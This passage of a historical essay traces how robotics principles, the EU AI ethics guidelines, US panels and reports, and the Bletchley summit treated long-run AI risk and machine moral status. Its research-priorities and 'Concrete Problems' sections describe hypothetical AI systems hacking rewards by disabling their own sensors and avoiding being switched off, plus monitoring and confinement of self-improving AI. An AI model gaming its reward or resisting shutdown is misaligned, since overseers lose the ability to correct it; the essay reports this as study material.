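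*Connection Science*, the journal that reprinted the principles, also published critical responses to them in 2017. In one of these, *Robots are not just tools* (Prescott, 2017), Tony Prescott, a cognitive scientist and roboticist at the University of Sheffield, objected that the principles went from describing what most robots are today to claiming what all robots must be. He traced the change through the wording, from "multi-use tools" in the first principle to "just tools" in the commentary on the second. Most people could accept "multi-use tools", but "just tools" implies that a robot can't also be something else, such as a companion. Scientists still dispute what emotion and intelligence are in humans, so Prescott saw no reason to assume in advance that machines could never have them.

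Prescott separated what robots are from how people see them, which gives four possible cases:

- Robots are just tools, and people see them as tools unless a deceptive design misleads them.
- Robots are just tools, but people see more in them, however obvious the machinery.
- Robots have significant psychological capacities, such as the ability to suffer, but people still see them as tools.
- Robots have such capacities, and people recognise them.

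He argued that the British principles address only the first case. The second case may already be common. In a 1944 experiment by the psychologists Heider and Simmel, viewers of an animation of simple moving shapes described the shapes as living beings, mostly as people. Some Japanese owners of Sony's robot dog Aibo reportedly mourned its loss. If people respond this way to plainly artificial things, making it clear that a robot is a machine may do little to prevent attachment.

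The third case matters most for the question of scope. Prescott cited a 2009 warning by the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger that we could unknowingly build robots that suffer. He thought ethicists should be asking how we would know if we had, though he did not claim that we had. He added that people convinced that robots are just tools might also miss the early signs of an AI improving itself beyond human level.

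Prescott also doubted that the principles would reassure anyone. In his experience, the distant scenarios were often what the public and the media most wanted to discuss, and a "rhetorical barricade" against them could seem condescending. If so, the principles may have undermined the public trust that officials wanted to win. Prescott disclosed that he was a director of a company that develops companion robots, so he had a commercial interest in the view that such robots can be more than tools, although his point about unnoticed suffering was unlikely to help sell them.

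Michael Szollosy (2017), in *EPSRC Principles of Robotics*, judged that the group had failed to create lasting principles because its members did not start with an adequate understanding of what it means to be human.

Boden and colleagues left the principles unchanged when they reprinted them. The fullest defence by anyone who helped write them is in Bryson's paper. Some roboticists had objected that their work requires deception, for example when a robot is meant to relieve loneliness. Bryson replied that experiments should test whether deception is necessary, but that it seemed unlikely, since people become emotionally engaged with fictional characters without being deceived. Others had objected that the fourth principle rules out robots ever being more than ordinary machines. She answered that every artefact has human authors, whatever it can do, and that if AI did change what it means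 to be a machine, telling users about the change would still satisfy the principle.

That answer does not deal with Prescott's third case, because a manufacturer can't tell users about suffering that nobody has detected. Bryson's own rule against building robots that suffer has the same problem, because engineers can't follow it without knowing which designs carry the risk, and finding that out would require research on machine consciousness. Her position is therefore a reason to do that research, even though nothing in the principles suggests it.

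Boden and colleagues report that the British Standards Institution incorporated the principles into its 2016 guide to the ethical design of robots, and that the Future of Life Institute's 2015 research priorities cited them. People who worried about very capable AI therefore knew of the principles and continued their work anyway. Bryson wanted the principles to become law, but in 2016 she did not yet know how to achieve that.

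### The dispute over electronic persons

The European Parliament soon considered an idea that conflicted with the British principles. In February 2017 it adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robotics, drafted by the Luxembourg member Mady Delvaux. The resolution asked the Commission to consider, as one option, eventually giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the legal status of "electronic persons", which would make the robots themselves responsible for making good any damage they caused.

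The proposal did not depend on robots being conscious. A company is a legal person that can own property and pay damages, even though nobody thinks it has feelings. In 2006, Asaro had recommended borrowing from corporate law for much the same reason.

In April 2018 more than 150 specialists in AI, robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter to the Commission opposing legal personality for robots. They argued that the idea overestimated even the most advanced robots and that no existing model of legal personality would fit. Robots with the status of natural persons would acquire human rights such as dignity and citizenship. The status of a company or a trust would not work either, since both have humans to represent and direct them. Some opponents also suspected that manufacturers would use the new status to escape liability, the same danger that the British academics had seen in treating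 robots as responsible agents.

The Commission did not take up the proposal, and in October 2020 Parliament itself declared that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. The argument had been mainly about who should pay when a robot causes harm. Rejecting electronic personhood does not answer the separate question of whether a robot could be harmed. But the Commission's expert group on AI began work only two months after the open letter, when any mention of rights for machines was likely to remind people of this dispute.

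### From the December draft to the April text

The group had 52 members from universities, companies and civil society, and the Commission gave it nine months to write ethics guidelines. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) gives the most detailed account of how the group worked. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer, had coordinated the group at the Commission but wrote the paper in her own name.

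On 18 December 2018 the High-Level Expert Group on AI published a draft for public comment. The first chapter, on ethical purpose, included a list of "critical concerns", the last of which was headed "Potential longer-term concerns". The group introduced it with a warning that members had found the passage highly controversial and had not agreed on it. They then gave three examples of developments that might be very unlikely but could do very great harm, and explained each in a footnote:

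- *Artificial consciousness*, meaning AI systems that may have subjective experience. The group noted that no theory of consciousness was widely accepted. If artificial consciousness were possible, it could create large amounts of suffering, and some systems might need to have rights. They added that laboratories in France, the United States and Japan already had the declared aim of building it.
- *Artificial moral agents*, meaning systems that reach normative judgments autonomously and act on them. The group wrote that such systems could make it hard to keep responsibility in human hands and could threaten human self-determination.
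- *Self-improving artificial general intelligence*, meaning AI that could develop more powerful successors without supervision. Its goals might drift away from human values, even if its designers had built those values in carefully.

The three examples closely match the subjects that EURON's contributors had set aside or passed over in 2006. This time an official body had named all three in a draft and had recommended investing resources in "minimizing epistemic indeterminacy about long-term risks", that is, in reducing uncertainty about them.

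The group presented the final text on 8 April 2019, after receiving more than 500 comments. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises the text's seven requirements, which range from human oversight to accountability. The final text still included the longer-term concerns, but they now took up one short paragraph in a closing section of examples.

| Subject | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
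|---|---|---|
| Position | First chapter, on ethical purpose | Closing section of examples |
| Artificial consciousness | Named in the main text, with a footnote on suffering and rights | Named in a footnote that lists possible concerns |
| Artificial moral agents | Named in the main text, with a definition and a warning | Named in the same footnote |
| Self-improving general AI | Named in the main text, with a footnote on losing alignment with human values | General AI and superintelligence named in the same footnote |
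| Disagreement | Members had not agreed, and asked the public for views | Many people consider these developments unrealistic |
| Recommended action | Keep the concerns in view and invest in reducing uncertainty | Keep the concerns in view and reassess them regularly |

The most visible change is the loss of the explanations. Readers of the final text could learn that some people worry about artificial consciousness, but not that the worry is about suffering. The change in the last row may matter more for research. Funding to reduce uncertainty would presumably have gone to researchers on these subjects, whereas a committee can carry out a regular assessment without funding any new work.

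Under the final guidelines, developers should consider some interests besides those of people alive today. The Commission's summary mentions future generations, the environment and "other living beings", categories that would not ordinarily include an artificial system.

### Metzinger's account

Metzinger, whose warning Prescott had cited, was a member of the group, representing the European University Association. *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, draws on interviews with him and other members and describes two disputes, both of which he lost.

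The first was about "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out. The group had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, of the online retailer Zalando, to define some. After several workshops they proposed a list that included autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens and covert AI systems. According to Metzinger, the industry representatives pushed to remove the term from the document. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) reports that the group's chair, the former Nokia executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä, told Metzinger to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses, and that industry members threatened to leave if the word stayed in.

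The second dispute was about the longer-term concerns. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the concerns remained in the document, but they don't quote either of them on the point. They also write that the section "disappeared completely", but a paragraph and a footnote survived.

Floridi's reported position is consistent with his "mind-less morality", which the EURON roadmap had described. In a 2016 *Aeon* essay, he argued that true artificial intelligence was logically possible but utterly implausible. Someone who holds both views could take the moral effects of today's software seriously and still regard a passage on conscious or self-improving machines as a distraction.

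In public statements at the time, Metzinger mainly blamed industry. In an article written the week the guidelines were published, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called them a compromise he was not proud of, though still the best in the world on the subject, and complained that they "ignore long-term risks". Times Higher Education reported that he told university leaders companies were cultivating ethical debates to delay regulation, a practice he called "ethics washing".

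Metzinger wrote in *Applied ethics* (2025) that when the guidelines appeared, "overconfident experts and industrial lobbyists" were still dismissing artificial consciousness, whereas "now it is everywhere". Because his account includes both groups, it fits the 2019 press report better than an account of industry alone would. He cites only the guidelines for this claim, so it remains his recollection.

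Metzinger probably wrote or strongly influenced the deleted passage. The draft's recommendation to invest uses the unusual phrase "epistemic indeterminacy", which is also a central term in his 2025 article, where it means that we don't know whether artificial consciousness will ever arise. He therefore knew at first hand what was at stake in the cut, but he also had a reason to judge it harshly.

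The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who was not a member of the group, wrote the day after publication that he and Metzinger had worked on material for the guidelines late in the process. None of it reached the final version. Häggström shared Metzinger's disappointment, his suspicion of industry's motives, and his view that neither the United States nor China had anything comparable. His account confirms that someone tried to add other text to the document, but it offers little evidence about who blocked it, since he does not report being present at the group's discussions.

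### Defending the change

According to Smuha, commenters on the draft disagreed most sharply about whether to include artificial general intelligence and artificial moral agents, and the group was divided in the same way. Members argued about it until the last hour of their last meeting. Most accepted that assessing long-term risks was important, but they disagreed about whether these particular developments were risks at all.

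Smuha also gives a reason to doubt that companies were behind this cut. She writes that on the most controversial points, including general AI, the dividing lines "often did not at all reflect the stakeholder groups". She had worked for the Commission and had an interest in showing that the process was fair, but her evidence is consistent with the report that two academics led the opposition.

A supporter of Metzinger could reply that academics are not always independent of industry. EUobserver reports that Google and Microsoft funded Floridi's laboratory at Oxford, and that at least nine of the group's academics and civil society representatives belonged to institutions with financial ties to large technology companies. Floridi answered that he did all his research and advisory work with full academic freedom and without influence from funders. Mohamed Abdalla, a University of Toronto researcher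 who has studied the industry's lobbying, suggested that funding can make views sympathetic to the industry more common without changing anyone's mind, because critics are less likely to apply for posts the industry pays for. That might affect who joins an expert group, but it does not show why Floridi objected to this passage. His published doubts about true AI would be enough to explain his objection.

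The group's defenders have mostly focused on its procedure and membership. Smuha pointed out that the members worked by consensus, so no stakeholder group could impose its views on the others. Any member could also write a dissenting opinion, but nobody did, which means Metzinger signed too. A Commission spokesperson told EUobserver that the members had diverse views and broad expertise, and explained the small number of ethicists by saying that the group's work "didn't only focus on ethics". About half the members represented business. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, a member who directed the industry association DigitalEurope, called the group very diverse.

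Consensus was less neutral than this defence suggests, because those who want to include a disputed subject have to persuade their opponents, who only have to keep refusing. The rules allowed a vote if consensus failed, but the members had a fixed deadline and wanted a document they could all sign. This made a threat to walk out powerful, and both the industry representatives and the two academics reportedly made one.

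The best argument for the change is that the guidelines were meant to be practical. The Commission wanted to help people who build and use AI systems, and Smuha stresses that the group was supposed to go beyond another list of principles. A company that sells software for sorting job applications can check it for bias but can do little about self-improving general AI, which is a good reason to keep such subjects out of a developer's checklist. The argument is weaker as a reason to drop the call for investment from a separate passage on long-term concerns, because that call was never addressed to such a company.

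Including a subject did not guarantee that the Commission would act on it either. In February 2019 another of its advisory bodies, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, expressed "serious concerns" about the early work on AI ethics. Research Professional News (2019) reported that the European Group's chair, Christiane Woopen, feared an approach that treated technological mastery as an end in itself. A year later the Commission published a white paper on AI without waiting for the expert group's final results. In Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, Metzinger and his fellow member Mark Coeckelbergh complained that the Commission had ignored the expert group's proposal for 720 professorships in AI ethics. They concluded that the few ethicists in the group had been "nothing but a fig leaf". When the Commission proposed a law on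 AI in 2021, it used only five of the group's seven requirements, according to EUobserver, and left out environmental and social well-being as too vague for a legal act. Even if the lost sentence about investing in long-term uncertainty had been kept, the Commission might well have left it out too.

### What other guidelines had in common

By 2019 governments, companies and professional bodies had published dozens of similar documents. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) analysed 84 of them and sorted their contents under 11 principles. Transparency, justice and fairness, the avoidance of harm, responsibility, and privacy each appeared in more than half. None of the 11 principles concerned what people might owe to a machine. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) examined 200 documents and identified 17 principles, including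 some as specific as intellectual property and children's rights, but none on the moral status of AI systems.

Both surveys suggest that the omission was normal, but neither measures how often it happened. The researchers grouped recurring themes, so a subject that only a few documents raised could be left out of the results. Counting principles also doesn't show whether a committee rejected a subject or never thought of it. A count wouldn't even show the change in the EU guidelines, because artificial consciousness was not among the group's principles in either version.

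In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2020) compared 22 guidelines and found that accountability, privacy and fairness appeared in about 80 per cent of them. Hagendorff suggested that these requirements are common because they are the ones engineers can most easily express in mathematical terms and meet with technical solutions. There is no accepted measure of consciousness, so if this explanation is right, guidelines would have been unlikely to cover it even if no expert had objected.

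The search for common ground probably also narrowed the agenda. The EU group adopted five principles for its draft from AI4People, a project led by Floridi. The project's members had compared six earlier sets of principles and condensed them. One of the six was the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, which include specific warnings about superintelligence and self-improving systems. The EU group welcomed this convergence because it brought out the documents' shared aims. Among the five principles, a warning about superintelligence falls under "do no harm", along with discrimination, invasions of privacy and damage to the environment.

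## How was long-run risk set aside, and where was it studied instead?

Between 2009 and 2016, American AI researchers and officials wrote three reports that discussed long-run risk openly but dealt mostly with other subjects. The danger they usually had in mind was an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design machines more intelligent than themselves, those machines design still better ones, and people lose control of the result.

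A committee can set this danger aside because it seems improbable or because it seems distant. If the danger is only distant, the exclusion should eventually end, whereas an improbable danger may never need attention. Neither reason rules out studying the danger in the meantime, and even the most sceptical of the three groups asked for some research.

### The AAAI panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of AAAI, convened a panel of leading AI researchers to consider the field's effects on society, and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. According to the terms of reference in AAAI's *Report from the Panel Chairs*, members were to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures". One member, Margaret Boden, helped draft the British principles of robotics in 2010.

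The panel divided into three subgroups, on long-term concerns, shorter-term challenges, and ethical and legal issues. After several months of e-mails and telephone calls, the members met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. That August, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported that the members were sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The long-term subgroup suggested telling the public how unlikely these outcomes were and refocusing attention on "actionable, shorter-term challenges".

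This is a judgment about likelihood, but the chairs gave almost no argument for it. The subgroup wanted scientists to share their reasons for feeling comfortable, yet the interim report does not include those reasons. The chairs came closest to an argument when they compared AI with molecular biology at the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where biologists had to decide urgently what to do about new methods of modifying genes. AI, by contrast, had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and its researchers openly called the pace somewhat disappointing. Slow progress is a good reason to think that self-improving machines are far off, but a weaker reason to think that people could control them once they existed.

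In the slides for *Intelligence Explosion*, a talk for the Future of Life Institute, Selman later recalled a general feeling on the panel that AI needed careful study but no urgent action. The warnings had come from outside the field, and the panellists had found them too alarmist. Five years later a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was starting to work. If faster progress was enough to change their view, the panel's confidence had probably depended more on timing than the 2009 wording suggests.

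The panel's members agreed that it would be valuable to develop methods for understanding and verifying how complex systems behave, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Some also wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" better and to work out how likely its different versions were.

The other subgroups made more specific proposals. The subgroup on shorter-term challenges recommended research on privacy, machines that can explain their reasoning and uncertainties, and malicious software that might learn about its victims over long periods. The ethics and law subgroup discussed who would be liable for a machine's unforeseen behaviour and what happens when a machine appears to care about people "when such feelings do not exist in reality". Like EURON's contributors, its members did not ask whether a machine could have emotions of its own.

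### Stanford's first study panel

Horvitz later started a much longer project at Stanford University. In a memo on its aims, *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traced the project's roots to the AAAI panel and its three subgroups. The new study's agenda included loss of control. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) quotes a passage in which the study's planners asked whether superintelligent machines could threaten humanity, and what research investments would help people understand and address that possibility.

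The study's first panel published its report, Stanford's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, in September 2016. In the summary, the panel reported finding "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". Nobody had developed machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent", and the panel thought it unlikely that anybody would in the near future.

Both statements are about timing, so a reader could accept them and still think the danger serious. But the recommendations the panel summarised did not address the planners' question about research investments. The panel called for more technical expertise in government and more research on the fairness, security, privacy and social effects of AI.

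The panel's design probably explains much of this. The panel looked only as far as 2030 and organised its work around eight areas, including transport, health care and entertainment. As in the EURON roadmap, a question about very capable machines in general did not fit any of them.

Oren Etzioni and Sarit Kraus served on both panels and may have carried over some of the earlier scepticism. But Horvitz, who had chaired the AAAI panel, still started a study with loss of control on its agenda, so serving on the AAAI panel did not commit anyone to excluding the subject.

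### The White House's argument

In May 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy announced a series of workshops on AI. The Future of Life Institute reported that many speakers at the first two, especially the one on law and governance, wanted to prioritize short-term concerns over artificial general intelligence. A workshop in June covered safety and control. The office also asked for written comments and received 161.

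The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that works on long-run risk, reproduced parts of these comments in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). It selected comments about safety and long-term outcomes, so the selection shows the range of opinion but not how common each opinion was.

Some of the comments nearly denied there was any risk to study. A representative of the US Chamber of Commerce wrote that fears of rogue AI rested on a misunderstanding, because AI operates within limits that humans set. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, thought doomsday scenarios belonged in science fiction and high-school debating clubs.

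In its comment, AAAI stated that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, but it also said that research on making AI safer and more robust was urgent and proposed a new discipline of "AI Safety Engineering". AAAI saw no difference in kind between losing control of an AI system and losing control of any other autonomous machine. On that view, long-run risk does not need its own field because ordinary safety engineering will cover it.

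The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University offered four topics that it called "shovel ready":

- overseeing a system when feedback from people is sparse
- making sure that a system doesn't resist interruption
- preventing a system from earning its reward by unintended shortcuts
- inferring what people value when they are not fully rational

The government published its conclusions in October 2016 in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The council's technology committee agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. It concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

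The committee's main reason, which did not depend on that forecast, was that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same" policies in the near to medium term whether or not fears about superintelligence were justified. It thought the best way to prepare for the speculative risks was to address existing problems with security, privacy and safety, while investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

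The argument depends on the claim that the policies are the same. Bill Hibbard, who had written a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, disputed that claim in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*. The government had recommended openness about AI systems that state and local authorities buy with federal money. Hibbard wanted openness about the purpose and methods of all advanced AI systems, and argued that the officials' recommendations were weak because they underestimated what AI would do. Someone who expected AI's impact to stay modest would have little reason to impose Hibbard's rule on every developer, so at least one policy depends on the forecast.

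The forecast was also less secure than the committee's summary suggests. In the report's covering letter, two senior officials called it very unlikely that machines would match human intelligence across the board within 20 years, or by 2036. Yet the report describes a survey in which half of the AI researchers who responded thought human-level AI at least 50 per cent likely by 2040. The two estimates are compatible only if most of that probability falls between 2036 and 2040. The committee did describe the survey's predictions as highly uncertain.

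Unlike the Stanford panel, the officials asked how they would know that the postponed problem was getting closer. Researchers suggested three kinds of milestone: a single system that handles a wide range of loosely defined tasks, such as a housecleaning robot as capable as a person; one method that replaces several separate ones; and progress on specific obstacles, especially the transfer of learning from one task to another. In an interview with *Wired*, President Barack Obama also thought it prudent to watch for signs that general intelligence was approaching. Watching for milestones gives a government a way to decide when to end the postponement. EURON's contributors set a ten-year window without providing a way to do this.

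The White House issued a research plan with the report, and in it long-run risk was plainly in scope. NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, from the programme that coordinates federal computing research, has a paragraph on "long-term AI safety and value-alignment". Its writers thought AI systems might eventually become able to rewrite much of their own software. They asked for research on four safeguards:

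- designs that monitor whether a system still behaves consistently with its designers' goals
- ways of confining a system while people evaluate it
- methods by which a system can infer what its users value
- values that a system provably can't lose when it modifies itself

A researcher who wanted to study self-improving machines could cite this one paragraph of the national plan in an application for federal money, though the paragraph contains no budget. MIRI, which had more reason than most to object if the White House report excluded long-run risk, called the report "very promising".

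### Improbable or only distant?

European researchers also put the subject off. The Foresight Lab at King's College London studied the social consequences of the Human Brain Project, a ten-year European programme in brain science and brain-inspired computing. In a report on future computing and robotics, the lab called it premature to talk about a "singularity", the moment when machine intelligence rapidly grows far beyond human intelligence. Veruggio had also used the word "premature" about robot consciousness.

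In this case the postponement did not last. A later paper from the project's ethics and foresight researchers, *Accompanying technology development in the Human Brain Project*, is about how to manage both the existential risk from general AI and the nearer hazards of specialised systems. The researchers thought the project might itself contribute significantly to AI development, which gave them a practical reason to return to the question.

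| Document | View of long-run risk | What its authors wanted |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI panel, 2009 | Unlikely | Reassurance for the public, and research on verifying complex systems |
| Stanford panel, 2016 | Not imminent | Research on fairness, security, privacy and social effects |
| White House report, 2016 | Speculative, with general AI decades away | Little effect on policy, but some long-term research and monitoring |
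| Federal research plan, 2016 | Self-improving AI may come eventually | Research on monitoring, confinement and values |
| King's College London report | Premature to discuss a singularity | Attention to nearer questions |

Only the AAAI panel called the danger unlikely, and even its members wanted related research. The others mostly postponed the problem. Together they gave sceptical readers good reason to work on something else, but none called the subject illegitimate. The more dismissive language came from lobbyists and think tanks.

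### Institutes of its own

Institutions for studying long-run risk already existed. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky and two donors founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became MIRI in 2013. Yudkowsky at first wanted to speed up the development of superhuman AI, but within a few years he turned to making it safe. In 2005 the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford to study large questions about humanity's prospects, including the risk of extinction.

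Both institutes existed before the EURON roadmap of 2006 and the AAAI report of 2009, so neither document can have caused the subject to move into separate institutes. The roadmap and the panel may have helped keep it there by giving roboticists and computer scientists an authoritative reason not to take it up.

Some of the people who wanted research on long-run risk found donors and did it themselves, so the subject was not undone science in the full sense that Frickel and colleagues gave the term. Their work was small in scale and had its own style. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) reports that the Oxford institute worked on how future systems might learn or carry out humanity's preferences, while MIRI studied safety problems that might arise in very advanced AI, at "a more philosophical level". Neither had yet paid much attention to modern machine learning,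 the method behind most of the recent progress. Separate institutions had therefore protected the subject but also kept it away from the engineers whose systems were improving fastest.

### Short-term and long-term work on one list

The 2015 research priorities were an attempt to bring the two groups together. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, wrote them with Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute and the physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. The priorities grew out of a conference that year on the future of AI, and more than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting them. The Future of Life Institute also gave grants for this kind of research.

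The short-term half is broad. Russell and colleagues wanted economists to forecast which jobs AI would automate, lawyers to settle who is liable when a self-driving car crashes, and philosophers to consider how such a car should weigh a small risk of injury against a large material cost. They also included privacy and autonomous weapons. For computer scientists they set out four kinds of research:

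- *Verification* is proving that a system meets its formal requirements.
- *Validity* is making sure that a system which meets them does not do something unwanted anyway.
- *Security* is preventing outsiders from manipulating it.
- *Control* is keeping people able to correct it once it is running.

Verification is not enough, because a system can fully meet a requirement that is itself wrong. A robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible can empty its container onto the floor and clean up the same dirt repeatedly. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is.

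The long-term half applies the same four headings to much more capable systems, so each distant problem appears as a harder version of a familiar one. Verification is harder when a system can rewrite itself. To trust its successor, the system would have to prove that the successor reasons soundly, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, blocks the obvious way of doing this. Control is harder because being switched off would stop a system from finishing almost any task, which gives it a reason to avoid being switched off. Researchers call a system without this tendency "corrigible", and Russell and colleagues thought work on building one was feasible and useful.

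They did not predict when such systems would arrive. They argued that the chance of success in the foreseeable future only had to be more than negligible to justify precautions, just as people insure a house that will probably never burn down. They also doubted that experts could safely call the chance negligible. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine", less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

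The comparison with insurance supports a modest investment, which is all the authors asked for. It does not show how much to spend, because that depends on the size of the risk and on whether early research would reduce it. A householder knows that insurance pays out after a fire, but nobody in 2015 knew whether a proof about self-modifying programs would help the people who eventually built such programs.

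Russell and colleagues thanked Horvitz, Selman and Thomas Dietterich, who had been on the AAAI panel, for their feedback on the text. They also quoted the panel's report in support of their own agenda, using it as a precedent for studying long-run risk, although it had played down that risk six years earlier. The quotation includes the panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion and its call for more research. It replaces the panel's scepticism about large-scale loss of control with an ellipsis, and it does not include the advice to refocus on shorter-term challenges.

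The long-term half also drew on at least six technical reports from MIRI. The list that leading AI researchers endorsed therefore included work from outside the universities, although under a separate heading.

Even this list had no items on algorithms that discriminate, machine consciousness, or what people might owe to a machine. Russell and colleagues did mention race, class and gender in connection with unequal incomes, and they stressed that their examples were not exhaustive.

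### Safety as the prevention of accidents

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared in June 2016, when its first author, Dario Amodei, was at Google. Amodei and colleagues limited their subject to accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

- *Negative side effects.* The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean, and nobody told it to care about vases.
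- *Reward hacking.* The robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its vision.
- *Scalable oversight.* The robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, and it can't ask a person about every object.
- *Safe exploration.* The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but never by putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet.
- *Distributional shift.* The robot uses what it learned in an office on a factory floor, where the same methods are dangerous.

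In the first two cases, the designers have given the robot the wrong goal. In the third, they can judge its behaviour correctly but not often enough. In the last two, the goal is right, and the harm comes from how the robot learns or from the limits of what it has learned.

Amodei and colleagues said they focused on accidents because public debate had concentrated on extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent machine with the wrong goal. They thought a productive discussion did not need such scenarios, which could make it speculative and imprecise. Researchers could run experiments on the five problems immediately, and Amodei and colleagues expected these problems to become more important as AI grew more capable. Like the White House committee a few months later, they looked for work that would be useful whether or not the larger fears were justified.

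"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" separated its subject from two other areas of work. It placed the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI in what it called the "Futurist Community", and contrasted that community's work with its own experimental approach. It also listed privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy separately as related problems.

The first boundary partly resembles the boundary work that Gieryn described. The paper separated its subject from futurism, which made it easier for a machine learning researcher to work on reward hacking without seeming to believe in a robot uprising. But it also cited the futurists' papers and took up some of their problems, so the separation was only partial.

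Amodei and colleagues wrote that they strongly supported work on fairness and the other topics on the second list, considered it urgent, and expected it to overlap fruitfully with their own. They were dividing up the labour and did not claim that accidents mattered more. They also did not invent the narrow use of "safety". They noted that people in public discussions often called the reduction of accident risk "AI safety", and they listed fairness under the heading "Related Problems in Safety". But a reader who saw only the title and the five problems could easily conclude that discrimination belonged to another field.

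Misuse is fairly easy to separate from accidents because somebody intends the harm, but fairness problems are much harder to separate. For example, Amodei and colleagues proposed training a speech recogniser on standard recordings and testing whether it could detect when it was failing on accented speech. An engineer would call these failures distributional shift, but they may also be discrimination against speakers with that accent.

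The National Science and Technology Council described a similar case, in which a company trains software to detect false names and the software learns to treat rare first names as suspicious. The software then wrongly rejects more people from a small ethnic group whose names are uncommon, even though the data represent the population accurately. This harm fits the definition of an accident because it is unintended and results from the design.

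The five problems spread quickly. Amodei spoke at the June workshop, and the council's October report reproduces the whole list, including the cleaning robot example. But the officials did not adopt the paper's separation of these problems from fairness. They discussed fairness and safety in the same chapter and called the two technically related, because in both cases engineers try to avoid unintended behaviour and to produce evidence that they have succeeded.

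### The Bletchley summit

Seven years later, Britain made long-run risk a main subject of the first international AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The organisers limited the summit to "frontier" AI, chiefly the most capable general-purpose models, and concentrated on misuse and loss of control. They set aside bias, misinformation and job losses, writing in their scope statement that they did not mean to minimise these problems and that existing international efforts were the best way to deal with them.

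Many of the people working on those harms were not persuaded. Two days before the summit, more than 100 trade unions, rights groups and individual campaigners published an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that called the summit a "missed opportunity". They objected that the guest list favoured large technology companies over the workers and communities most affected by AI. They argued that AI was already harming many people, such as those fired by an algorithm or unfairly marked by one as a bad risk for a loan. The US vice-president, Kamala Harris, made a similar point in London on the first day of the summit, asking whether an older man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm does not also face an existential threat.

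Like most of the earlier exclusions, this one was partial. One of the four opening-day discussions of risk covered frontier AI's effects on society, including bias and inequality, and the declaration endorsed by 28 countries and the European Union mentions fairness, privacy and the reduction of bias. The protest was as much about who took part as about the text, and the declaration's wording could not resolve the complaint about participation.

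By late 2026, legislators and the leading laboratories treated loss of control as a current policy and engineering problem, though governments still disagreed about how strictly to regulate it.

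## Did research on machine consciousness and moral status stall?

Research on what people might owe to machines was growing before the EURON roadmap came out and kept growing after 2006. If the early agendas had discouraged work on the subjects they set aside, publications would have been expected to slow or fall. Research on machine consciousness progressed less evenly. The field was expanding in 2006, but its dedicated journal stopped publishing in 2014 and returned under a new name about six years later. In the 2020s, philosophers and consciousness scientists brought both subjects to a much wider audience, with little help from roboticists.

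### Why so many authors complained of neglect

Harris, who wrote the most detailed history of research on the moral treatment of machines, works at the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people extend moral concern to new groups. Harris wrote the history partly to encourage more research, and so had a reason to look for choices that had held the subject back.

Harris began with the 294 publications that Harris and Anthis (2021) had collected for *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, checked the reference lists of the important ones, and used Google Scholar to find later works that cited them. Harris set no strict rules for inclusion but favoured academic works in English that discussed the subject in some depth and seemed to have arisen independently. The narrative covers eleven strands of work, including science fiction, animal ethics, legal scholarship and human-robot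 interaction. Harris infers influence mainly from citations and warns that they can mislead, because authors sometimes omit a work that influenced them or cite one they found only after forming their views.

Harris suggests that the early definitions of machine ethics and roboethics may explain why writers such as David Levy in 2009, Thomas Metzinger in 2013 and David Gunkel in 2018 complained of neglect. This would explain only their perception, which could be wrong. In 2007, for instance, the philosopher Steve Petersen called the ethics of robot servitude "strangely neglected" but had missed most of the existing work on legal rights for machines.

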